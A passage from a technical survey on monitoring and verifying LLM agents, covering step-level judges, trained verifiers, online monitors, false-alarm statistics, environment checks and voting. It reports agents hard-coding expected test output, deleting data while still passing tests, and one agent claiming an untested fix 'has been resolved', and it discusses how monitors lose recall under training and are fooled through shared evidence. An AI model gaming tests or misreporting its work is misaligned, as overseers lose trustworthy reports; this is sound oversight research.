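A monitor can get worse even if the agent never learns to hide anything. Suppose a PRM catches 80 of every 100 bad steps, and developers train the agent on its scores. The agent stops making 90% of the mistakes the PRM catches but still makes all the mistakes the PRM misses. That leaves 28 bad steps where there were 100, and the PRM catches eight of them, so its recall has fallen from 80% to 29%. Alarms have dropped by 90% but bad steps by only 72%, so counting alarms would overstate the agent's improvement.

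Developers who want to use a PRM for both purposes therefore need to measure its recall again after training, on new runs labelled by people. It is safer to keep a second monitor out of the reward altogether, preferably one that relies on different evidence, such as the state of the files instead of the agent's account of them. This separation weakens if developers train several versions of an agent and release the one that sets off the fewest alarms, because doing so selects for agents whose errors the second monitor misses.

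## Finding the step where a run went wrong

A step-level verifier used to find the source of a failure must identify the first mistake in a run or report that there is none. The verifier is often a general-purpose language model, called a judge, that reads the task and the numbered steps and outputs a step number. It can pick the wrong step, miss a mistake, or flag a mistake in a run that has none.

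### How well general-purpose models do

Rahman and colleagues tested six judges on TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 completed and annotated runs, 885 of which contain a mistake. Two people independently located the first mistakes and agreed on the exact step with a kappa of 0.73, so the reference answers are somewhat uncertain. The table gives the share of faulty runs in which each judge named the right step or came within three steps of it.

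| Judge | Software, exact | Software, within 3 | Terminal, exact | Terminal, within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

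The best judges get within three steps of the mistake about half the time. A near miss is more useful when it is too early than too late, because a developer reading forward from an early guess will soon reach the mistake.

Judges did much better on the bioinformatics runs, where GPT-5.5 named the exact step 63% of the time. The faulty runs in that set average only 12 steps, but the tasks are also different, so length may not be the whole reason. Qi and colleagues found a similar decline in accuracy with length across several other benchmarks. The existing methods they tested were right on 35% to 50% of short runs and on fewer than 15% of the longest.

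The judges also differ in how readily they report a mistake. The shares of clean runs in the next table are calculated from the precision and recall that Rahman and colleagues published.

| Judge | Software: faulty runs flagged | Software: clean runs flagged | Terminal: faulty runs flagged | Terminal: clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
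| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored badly on software mostly because it often reported no mistake. When it flagged a faulty run, it named the right step 23% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's 27%.

On software and terminal work, the judges that Rahman and colleagues tested were poor both at telling whether a run failed and at finding where. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the first task is much easier, because F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) reached 69.9% on software and 88.2% on terminal work. But so many of the runs are faulty that a judge that flagged every run would score 67.5% and 85.7%, and five of the six judges did worse than that on software.

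### Marked mistakes and lost chances

OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave these two models the TRAVERSE instructions, along with 47 failed and ten successful software runs. Each model named a mistake in 46 of the failed runs and eight of the successful ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 36 failed runs and four successful ones. Successful runs can contain real mistakes, but a human annotator flagged only one of the ten, and Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages as the human, flagged none. The two newer models therefore seem to raise even more false alarms than GPT-5.5, although ten runs is a small sample.

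GPT-6 Astra was consistent, giving the same answer on all three attempts for 19 of 20 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so for six.

Shen and colleagues also checked whether the steps that judges named were where the agent lost its chance of success. They estimated that chance before and after each step from sampled continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* does for its soft labels. They tested 95 steps, with at least 16 continuations on each side. The success rate did not fall at 64 of them, fell by less than 20 percentage points at 27, and fell by more at only four.

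With 16 continuations, each success rate has a standard error of up to 12 points, so some small drops will have gone unnoticed. Most large drops would have shown up, and they were rare. In 43 of the 162 answers that named a step, the agent's chance of success was already close to zero before that step.

A step can be a real mistake even if the success rate barely falls there. Suppose an agent treats minutes as hours in nine out of ten attempts at the delivery-time task, and nothing else can go wrong. Its chance of success is 10% before it makes the mistake, so the mistake can lower that chance by only ten points. A judge that names this step correctly identifies the error, but the 10% chance of success beforehand is more useful for deciding when to abandon the run.

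The study's main agent was a 27-billion-parameter open model with its reasoning turned off, and a stronger agent's chance of success might drop at different points. Measuring one run took 331 continuations on average, so the method is suited to testing judges but needs far too much computation for live monitoring.

### Scout, a verifier trained on step labels

If general-purpose models are poor at this task, a smaller model trained for it might do better. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier with four billion parameters, to label every step of a run as correct or incorrect. Its answer is the first step it labels incorrect.

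Their human-verified labels came without reasons, so they gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and had it write an analysis of every step. They kept an analysis only if its verdicts matched the labels exactly. This left 2,416 examples, and they trained Scout to imitate 1,904 of them. In a second stage, Scout wrote four analyses for each run, and reinforcement learning with GRPO favoured the ones that best matched the labels.

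If the reward for this second stage required every label to match, it would give almost no signal on a long run, because one wrong label would reduce it to zero. A natural alternative is to average two recalls: the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct and the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The table shows what happens on an invented run with 27 correct steps and three incorrect ones.

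| Scout's labels | Recall on correct steps | Recall on incorrect steps | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Every step incorrect | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Finds 1 mistake, wrongly flags 12 steps | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Finds 2 mistakes, wrongly flags 3 steps | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If the reward is the average, a clumsy first attempt to find mistakes scores lower than labelling every step as correct. Early in training, most of a model's attempts are clumsy, so it would learn to stop looking. If the reward is the product, labelling every step as correct or every step as wrong scores zero, while a clumsy attempt scores above zero, so the reward always favours looking for mistakes.

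The product is still zero if Scout finds none of the mistakes. When that happens in all four analyses of a run, GRPO has nothing to compare. Rahman and colleagues therefore add a smaller reward for being right about whether the run contains a mistake at all:

r = 0.7 · (step score) + 0.3 · (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

On a faulty run, the step score is the product of the recalls. On a clean run, it is 1 if Scout labels every step as correct, but a single false alarm reduces both the score and the reward from 1 to 0.

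Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the general-purpose judges, including on bioinformatics runs, which were not in its training data. But their tables give localisation scores only for the six judges, not for Scout, so the size of its lead is unclear.

Scout can help developers choose among finished runs. An agent attempts a task several times, and the developer keeps the run that Scout estimates is most likely to be correct. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Scout to choose gave 84.3%, or about five fewer successful tasks. On 500 software tasks, Scout reached 78.0%, compared with 75.6% to 76.8% for single attempts by three leading agents. On bioinformatics tasks, the success rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

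Scout probably helped most on terminal work because most of its training runs came from there. If any of those runs attempted the same tasks as the test, familiarity with those tasks may also have helped. A verifier could also choose well among whole runs without finding the step where a run went wrong.

### Finding a conflict to quote

Qi and colleagues' method, TRAJDEBUG, prompts an existing language model in stages and needs no training. Its central rule is that an error must be a conflict between two passages the model can quote. One passage shows what the agent committed to, and the other shows what this contradicts, such as the task instructions, an earlier tool result or another part of the same step.

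TRAJDEBUG would handle the invented delivery-time run, in which the agent takes minutes for hours at step 5, as follows:

1. It summarises each step at three levels of detail. When it examines step 5, it reads that step in full, the two before it in medium detail and the rest in brief.
2. It records the conflict between the plan and the file. It also records the wrong library at step 2 if it can quote something that the choice contradicts.
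3. It groups conflicts that contradict the same thing. The calculation at step 9 and the answer at step 12 join the misread units from step 5 as one error.
4. It checks whether the agent resolved each error and whether the error left a lasting effect. The agent replaced the library at once, so that error drops out. The units remain wrong in the final answer, so that error stays.
5. A language model chooses among the remaining errors and names the step where the chosen one began, here step 5.

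An error that the agent fixed can also stay on the list if the repair used up more than half the run.

Across seven sets of failed runs, TRAJDEBUG identified the critical step 34.1% of the time. The same underlying model was right 25.7% of the time when prompted directly, and the best directly prompted model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 31.3% of the time. On the 86 longest runs, which averaged 120 steps, TRAJDEBUG was right on 21 (24.4%) and the best direct prompts on 15 (17.4%). These scores aren't comparable with those on TRAVERSE, because every run here had failed, so the judge never had to consider that there might be no mistake.

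Requiring quotations guards against invented errors, but some real errors leave nothing to quote. In the website run, no text contradicted the agent's false belief about its folder until Git's error message at step 23.

### Watching a run in progress

TRAJDEBUG checks each step for conflicts using only that step and the ones before it, so this part could work online. The later stages require information about how the run ended. An online monitor doesn't have that information, and its results are much weaker.

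Zhao and colleagues' monitor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was usually right when it raised an alarm, but it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in. This is partly because lock-in often comes at the same step as the decisive error. Even a monitor that detected every decisive error immediately could have flagged only 61% of failures in advance.

With only the task's name, the monitor caught 18.2% of the cases where lock-in had passed. Adding the task's core requirements raised this to 28.8%, though the gain depended on the cause of the error.

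| Cause of the decisive error | Recall, task name only | Recall, with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Outside obstacle | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Gap in capability | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |

An agent blocked by an outside obstacle usually shows signs of it, such as repeating a command that keeps failing, but an agent that ignores a requirement may look competent to anyone who doesn't know the requirement. Giving the monitor the full task description is therefore an easy improvement, though the monitor still missed more than three-quarters of the errors in which an agent ignored a requirement.

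Other monitors also struggle early in a run. In *Last Step Matters*, a 2026 study of early failure prediction, the language model GLM-5.1 monitored an agent searching the web for hard-to-find facts. Its scores had an AUROC of 0.68 halfway through the runs and 0.81 at the end. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) suggests one reason. In the conversations and agent runs it covers, only a small share of turns were highly relevant to the eventual failure, and these tended to come late.

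Labeling every partial run in the training data by its final outcome can make the problem worse, because the sound opening steps of a failed run then count as examples of failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead divides each failed run at the first critical error that the agent never corrected, and trains the monitor to treat the steps before that point as healthy and only those after it as failing. Mistakes in locating that error in hindsight carry over into the online monitor.

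### Detectors trained on planted errors

Because labelling real runs is slow, some developers plant errors in successful ones, so they already know which step is faulty. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one step in each of about 32,000 successful runs and had a language model write a continuation consistent with the change. The planted errors included false reasoning, wrong tool calls, pointless loops and continuing after the task was finished. They then trained a four-billion-parameter detector, also called TrajAD, to identify the faulty step and describe what was wrong.

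TrajAD got both right on 53.8% of test runs, while untrained models of four to eight billion parameters stayed below 10%. A version of the detector trained without household tasks reached 38.3% on them, compared with 52.5% for one trained with them. It was still almost as good at telling faulty runs from normal ones.

TrajAD is meant to check a run at fixed intervals and send the agent back when it finds an error. But the test runs include the steps after the planted error, so the scores measure error detection in hindsight. The planted steps may also be easy to guess. In early tests, models named the right step up to about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying what was wrong with it, so the final score also requires a description of the error.

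Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found similar clues in other benchmarks. In one set of 311 household runs with planted errors, a simple word-based classifier that saw each step in isolation found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1, reading whole runs, found it 58.8% of the time. The classifier couldn't compare a step with the rest of the run, so it must have recognised the wording of the planted errors.

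Planting the errors cut off the agent's written reasoning after the faulty step, which left a second clue to the error's location. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these runs, and both scored nearly 100%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the smaller model's accuracy fell by about 98 points and the larger model's by 31 to 36. Untrained judges' accuracy fell by at most nine points.

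One test shows how much this can matter when a detector checks a run that is still in progress. After each turn, the detector had to classify whether an error had occurred, and it got credit only if its first alarm identified the right turn.

| Detector | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, current turn only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Classifier trained on a model's internal activity | 77.8% | 30.9% |
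| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The trained classifiers lost most of their accuracy on natural errors. But the tasks also differed, since all the coding errors were planted and most errors in other agent tasks were natural. Within those other tasks, the classifiers' accuracy gap between planted and natural errors shrank to about ten points and could be due to chance. Even so, a detector trained on planted errors needs a test on natural ones before anyone relies on it, and TrajAD's published scores don't include such a test.

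### Judging an action before it runs

Some mistakes need to be caught before the command runs. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, a safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data, and 75% of these were irreversible. The human-verified labels count 54% of the unsafe steps as correct, because they are based on whether a step leads away from a solution, and deleting someone's files may not. A verifier trained on these labels, as Scout is, would learn to let such actions through.

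Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, check each proposed action before the agent runs it. They first combine past runs from the same environment into a graph. Each distinct action is a point, and a line connects two actions if one followed the other in some run. Each line also stores a numerical summary of what the agent observed between the two actions. A graph neural network then learns which paths tend to end in an error.

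When the agent proposes a new action, the network classifies the path leading up to it. It might predict that the agent is repeating itself, or that a precondition is missing, such as having a plate before washing it. The agent then receives a warning with the predicted type of error, but no correct action, and can choose again.

The network classified actions correctly 62% to 93% of the time across four simulated environments and three agents. Language models without access to past runs did far worse. But on travel planning, where the network did best, at 92.8%, a classifier based on word frequencies scored 93.4%, so high accuracy doesn't always depend on the graph.

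The warnings improved agents' task completion rate by 14.7% on average. In the science environment, warnings from inaccurate language-model judges also helped, which suggests some of the benefit comes from making the agent reconsider.

The method depends on the same actions recurring across past runs, which is realistic in a simulated kitchen with a limited set of commands. But in a terminal, an agent can write a command that no earlier run contains, and the nearest match in the graph may behave quite differently.

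### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If it raises a false alarm on 3% of correct steps, independently each time, it will interrupt 78% of clean 50-step runs, because the probability of no false alarms in 50 steps is 0.97⁵⁰ = 0.22.

| False alarms per step | 35 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 66% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 30% | 39% | 87% |
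| 0.1% | 3% | 5% | 18% |

If an agent fails on 100 of 1,000 fifty-step runs, a monitor with a 3% chance of a false alarm at each step would interrupt about 704 of the 900 clean runs. Even if it caught every failure, only 12% of the runs it interrupted would be failing.

The monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate of 2% to 3% on early parts of successful runs. If it checked every step, it might still not interrupt most successful runs, because it reads nearly the same text each time and will tend to repeat its mistakes on the same runs. If all the false alarms fell on the same 3% of runs, it would interrupt only those. The share of successful runs interrupted is between 3% and 78%, and developers can measure it by counting interrupted runs instead of false alarms per step.

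If false alarms are independent, checking every ten steps instead of every step lowers the chance of a false alarm during a run from 78% to 14%, but a mistake can then go unchecked for up to nine steps. Requiring two alarms in a row instead lowers the chance to about 4%, with a shorter delay, though most of that improvement disappears if the monitor repeats the same false alarm.

A more principled approach is to let evidence build up over the run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a framework called E-valuator, which takes the scores from any step-level verifier and tracks how much better they fit a failing run than a successful one:

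Mₜ = (probability of the scores so far in failing runs) / (probability of the scores so far in successful runs)

The monitor raises an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/α, where α is the share of successful runs that the developer is willing to interrupt. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

Suppose a verifier gives a low score to 30% of steps in failing runs and 10% in successful ones, independently at each step. A low score multiplies M by 3, and a normal score multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. Three low scores in a row raise M from 1 to 27 and set off the alarm. After a single low score, five normal ones bring M back below 1.

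In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so M does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, M therefore reaches 20 in at most 5% of successful runs, however long they are. Raising an alarm at every low score would interrupt 99.5% of successful 50-step runs.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured how often repeated testing causes false alarms in a different setting, the monitoring of systems that evaluate language models. A standard statistical test with a nominal 5% error rate, repeated after every observation, falsely signaled a change in 75% of the data streams from one source and 67% from another. A sequential method similar to E-valuator did so in 3%.

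E-valuator's guarantee is weaker in practice because a developer has to estimate both probabilities from past runs. If new tasks are harder than the ones in those runs, even successful runs may get more low scores, and false alarms can exceed the limit.

The other drawback is delay. In the invented example, a failing run would typically take about 20 steps to set off the alarm. In the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. A more accurate verifier would shorten the delay because each score would provide stronger evidence.

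## Checking steps against the environment and by repeated sampling

A judge that reads only the transcript has the same evidence as the agent, so it tends to miss the same mistakes. In the website run, for example, nothing in the record of step 2 showed which folder the agent was in.

Wang and colleagues express the problem as a conditional probability. If M₁ means that the first check misses an error and M₂ that the second one does, then

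P(both miss) = P(M₁) · P(M₂ | M₁)

Suppose an agent overlooks 40 of every 100 mistakes, and a judge misses 30 of the same 100. If their misses are independent, 12 mistakes get past both. But if the judge misses 70% of the 40 the agent overlooked, 28 get past both. The judge's overall miss rate is 30% in both cases, so testing the judge alone would not reveal the difference.

Adding more judges doesn't help much if they all rely on the same evidence. Wang and colleagues cite Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors worked through a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

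A transcript can also contain claims that no observation supports. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, a team of agents had to fix a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, where a slider blocked input to other controls. One agent ran a test that opened an interactive window, but nobody operated it, and the only output was a message about fonts. The agent still reported that the issue "has been resolved", adding that its output was "just an example". The planning agent then stated that the fix had been tested and ended the task. Wang and colleagues suggest linking every claim that something was tested to a record of the test, and requiring the planner to read that record.

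### What tests add

Tests often give software agents independent evidence of mistakes and of whether a fix worked. Rahman and colleagues use this to explain why software agents solved 72% of tasks after a first mistake, while terminal agents solved only 19% despite noticing their mistakes more often. A terminal agent may know that something is wrong but have no comparable way to check its fix. Agents analysing bioinformatics data tended both to miss their mistakes and to leave them unfixed.

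The samples are small and the tasks differ. Mistakes in a terminal, for example, may be harder to undo. A better experiment would give agents the same software tasks with and without access to the tests.

Tests also cover only what their writers thought to check. Some agents in the study passed a test by hard-coding the expected output, and others deleted data but still passed the final tests.

### Evidence for work without tests

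Wang and colleagues had Claude judge which controls could have observed and reached the error in each of the 95 failed runs. The table shows the eight controls that could have reached the most runs. More than one control could have reached the same run, but the last column counts each run once, under the control that Claude considered most direct.

| Control | What it does | Runs reached | Most direct control |
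|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads evidence that the agents did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal and limits before work starts | 67% | 17 runs |
| Re-checking the environment | Compares a belief with the actual state before the agent acts on it | 43% | 17 runs |
| Stall rule | Ends or escalates a run that is going nowhere | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded sources | Links each stored fact to where it came from | 38% | 20 runs |
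| Human review | Lets a person inspect or veto the work | 33% | 0 runs |
| Runtime policy | Blocks forbidden actions | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests | Check the result against a requirement | 21% | 8 runs |

These figures come from judging transcripts, not from re-running the agents with the controls in place. The 74% for independent judges is especially optimistic because it assumes that the judge recognises the relevant evidence, and even the best transcript judges tested on TRAVERSE often missed the faulty step. The figure for tests is low partly because most of the sample consists of questions that come with no tests for the agent to run.

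A task contract records the required outcome, what is out of scope, what evidence will count as proof, and what the agent may do. It stays the same when the plan changes. In ten of the 95 runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. A judge that compared the team's work with the manager's version could have approved a good answer to the wrong question. Giving the judge the original contract could have allowed it to detect the changed task.

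Recorded sources work best against fabrication. In the hypothetical delivery-time run, the agent would have to link its claim that "the times are in hours" to a line in the file, and the unit on that line is minutes. Wang and colleagues also want each stored fact to include the version of its source, the time of observation, any uncertainty and the conclusions that depend on it. If the fact turns out to be wrong, the harness can find everything the agent built on it. A link doesn't prove that the agent read the source correctly, so something still has to compare the claim with the source.

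Re-checking the environment means reading its actual state again just before relying on it. The check has to cover the state the agent acts on. If an agent tests a program, then edits it and releases the edited version, the passing test doesn't apply to the release. Some state is also slow to update or impossible for the agent to read.

### Verifiers that investigate

Checks like these are easy to program when the developer knows what to look for. For more open-ended tasks, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a verifier that decides for itself what to inspect. The verifier, VAGEN, judges agents that operate desktop and phone apps through the screen, where the deciding evidence may be in a file or a setting that no screenshot shows. It starts with the cheapest evidence:

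1. It reads the task, the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these settle the matter, it stops.
2. Otherwise, it looks at earlier screenshots.
3. If it is still unsure, it investigates the environment with commands, Python code or the app itself. To verify that an agent bought a book, for example, it can open the order page.

The first-stage summary leaves out the agent's plans because a weak agent's text often contains false statements. One transcript judge was slightly less accurate on a weak agent's runs when it read the action history as well as the screenshots.

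On 361 desktop tasks attempted by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN agreed with human verdicts 92.9% of the time. The best judge that read only the recorded run agreed 84.7% of the time, and ProRe, an earlier method that relies more heavily on probing the environment, agreed 87.3% of the time. When Cui and colleagues removed VAGEN's tools for interacting with the environment, its agreement with the benchmark's test scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, about the same as the judges that read only the recorded run.

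The scripts were a flawed reference. They passed 55.9% of the runs, while people passed about 66%, judging by the published precision and recall. So in about one run in ten, the scripts seem to have reported a failure where people accepted the result.

VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to verify a desktop run, while the agent took an average of 28.5 to carry it out. That is too slow to repeat after every step, but it could be worth doing at milestones or before an irreversible action. A verifier that clicks and runs commands can also change the state it is checking. Cui and colleagues therefore tested a read-only version, which could check the same environment several times and take a majority vote. This improved its accuracy further.

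### Good work that fails and bad work that passes

An environment check may show that the goal hasn't been reached without showing whether the agent made a mistake. A shop may be out of stock, or a website may demand a login that the agent doesn't have. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, handle this by giving each run two scores. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned for carrying out the parts of the task:

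process score = points earned / points available

The outcome is pass or fail, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall gets full process credit and fails on the outcome. An agent that gives up after one failed search loses process points, because it could have tried again.

The Universal Verifier writes its scoring criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. When one model call both wrote and applied the criteria, it tended to tailor them to what the agent had done. The verifier then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them priority over the agent's claims. A separate pass looks for side effects nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the shopping basket.

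The table compares the outcome verdicts of the verifier by Rosset and colleagues with human labels on two sets of web tasks. WebVoyager and WebJudge are earlier judges. Rosset and colleagues also tested them with the newer model that their verifier uses.

| Verifier | Failed runs passed, 140-run set | Successful runs rejected, 140-run set | Failed runs passed, 106-run set | Successful runs rejected, 106-run set |
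|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Rosset and colleagues credit the design for the improvement, but on the 140-run set the newer model alone accounts for most of the drop in false passes. The design's clearest benefit there is that the verifier avoids false passes without rejecting even more good runs. It still rejects nearly a third of good runs. That may be acceptable for filtering training data, but in a monitor, each of those rejections would be a false alarm.

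The human labels also contain mistakes. After annotators of the 106-run set saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure. Some had presumably missed a failure, but others may have been wrong to accept the verifier's reasoning. Unlike VAGEN, the Universal Verifier reads only the recorded run, so it can't find a problem that never appeared on screen.

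### Voting on every step

In repeated sampling, the system asks a model for the same step several times and compares the answers, instead of gathering new evidence about the step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in a system called MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

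MAKER makes each move a separate task. Each model call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but not the rest of the history. It returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then goes on to the next move. With k = 3, an answer could win by three votes to none or four to one.

If each vote is correct with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the chance that the correct answer wins is

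P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This is the solution to the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet until one is a fixed amount ahead. The chance of getting s steps right is this probability raised to the power s. For p = 0.99:

| Lead required (k) | One step correct | All 1,000 steps correct | All 1,048,575 steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 90% | Almost 0 |
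| 3 | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 99.999999% | 99.999% | 98.9% |

With k = 1, the first answer is accepted, as it would be without voting. Raising the required lead k by one vote makes an error at a given step about 99 times less likely. The average number of votes grows much more slowly, reaching only 3.06 for a lead of three at this accuracy. To keep the overall chance of success fixed, k must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

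Voting works only if the steps are small. If the model had to answer all 1,000 steps at once, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and collecting enough matching answers would take impractically many attempts. Voting after each step stops an error before later steps can build on it.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Its error rate per step was on the order of one in a thousand, low enough for k = 3 to suffice, and MAKER made every move correctly.

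### Why agents rarely meet the conditions

Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt gave the model a strategy that determines every move, so it only had to follow instructions. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could have done the same, but they wanted to test reliable execution. In a preliminary experiment, a version of MAKER that also had to divide up the task multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% on six-digit numbers. But multiplication also has a definite answer and a natural way to split it up, unlike much of what agents do.

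The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time on 999 steps but only 40% of the time on one. With k = 3, the chance of completing all 1,000 steps falls from 99.9% to 23%. Raising k to 5 lowers it to 12%, because with more votes the model's most frequent answer is more likely to win, even if it is wrong.

MAKER nearly ran into this problem when one step took 18 votes to decide, because several answers misread the same list of disks and treated the bottom disk as the top one. Meyerson and colleagues had reduced such shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, and the model's reasoning seemed to have gone wrong before it produced them. Rewording the prompt between samples might also help, but the team did not test this.

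Counting votes requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. MAKER required an exact match, which is easy to check for a move in a puzzle. Two terminal commands can look different and do the same thing, or differ by one character and do different things. There may also be several good next steps, such as reading either of two relevant files, which would split the vote even though no answer was wrong. A model could group equivalent answers, but its mistakes would affect the count.

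Sampling must also leave the environment unchanged. An agent can propose a command five times and run only the one that wins the vote, but it can't send five emails and choose the best one. If the agent must see what each command does before choosing, voting needs an environment that can be reset, as sampled continuations do.

Even when all these conditions hold, voting adds no information about the environment. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes MAKER's random redundancy from deterministic checks. In Towers of Hanoi, a program could check that a move is legal. In the website run, every sample at step 3 would have started from the same empty result. A large majority would probably have proceeded as if the change of folder had worked, and voted to start work in the wrong place.

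## Using the agent's own uncertainty as an alarm

Voting discards the losing answers, but disagreement among the samples indicates how uncertain the agent is. Its uncertainty is higher when five samples propose five different next steps than when all five propose the same one. This uncertainty can serve as an alarm without a second model to judge the run, and some ways of measuring it take almost no extra compute. However, the alarm can miss errors that the agent makes with high confidence.

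### What each signal measures and costs

For every token it writes, a language model calculates a probability for each token it could have written. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, turn these probabilities into three uncertainty scores for a proposed action of L tokens:

- **Sequence score:** −Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token
- **Perplexity score:** the same sum divided by L
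- **Mean token entropy:** the average over the L tokens of −Σ p log p, summed over every token the model could have written at that point

The sequence score penalises long commands. For example, a 20-token command in which every token has probability 0.93 scores 1.45, while a four-token command with probabilities 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.95 scores 1.36. The long command has the higher score even though the model gave every token in it a high probability. The perplexity score reverses the order, at 0.07 for the long command and 0.34 for the short one.

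Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. When the chosen token has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 if one other token has the remaining 0.5, and 2.65 if fifty others share it equally.

Another signal, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the answer "True" when it is shown its own step and asked whether the step is correct. A simpler signal is stated confidence, which the model writes as a number between 0 and 1. To measure disagreement, the harness samples the step several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how evenly the answers are spread across the groups.

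*From Uncertainty to Action* (Hanwen Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute several signals required for an agent built on the open model Gemma-4-31B. The agent itself used an average of 7,529 tokens per step, mostly to read the history.

| Signal | Needs token probabilities | Extra tokens per step | With the history cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability and entropy | Yes | 0 | 0 |
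| P(True) | Yes | 7,559 | 33 |
| Stated confidence | No | 7,604 | 75 |
| Disagreement between samples | Only in some versions | Several more generations | Several more generations |

Without caching, P(True) and stated confidence roughly double the tokens per step. With caching, they add about 1% or less.

Signals that take more compute aren't necessarily better. Piatrashyn and colleagues collected 2,411 steps from an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and had GPT-5.2 label each step as good or bad. The three token scores separated good steps from bad with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, while twelve measures based on repeated samples scored 0.55 to 0.67. The token scores worked better on the action than on the reasoning before it (0.60 to 0.68), probably because a model can word the same thought in many ways.

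Stated confidence works even with closed models, but it may barely vary. The Gemma agent gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 at 86% of its steps, so confidence can't be used to rank those steps against each other.

### Carrying uncertainty from step to step

An uncertainty score for a single step doesn't include the agent's uncertainty about the steps it builds on. *SAUP* (Qiwei Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who asks an agent whether her camera footage of a neighbour entering her garage could serve as evidence in court. The agent looks up the definition of surveillance and concludes that it could, without checking privacy law or the rules on evidence. The agent's uncertainty about the last step alone would not reveal this gap in its research.

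SAUP combines the scores of all N steps into one:

U = √[ (1/N) · Σ (Wᵢ · Uᵢ)² ]

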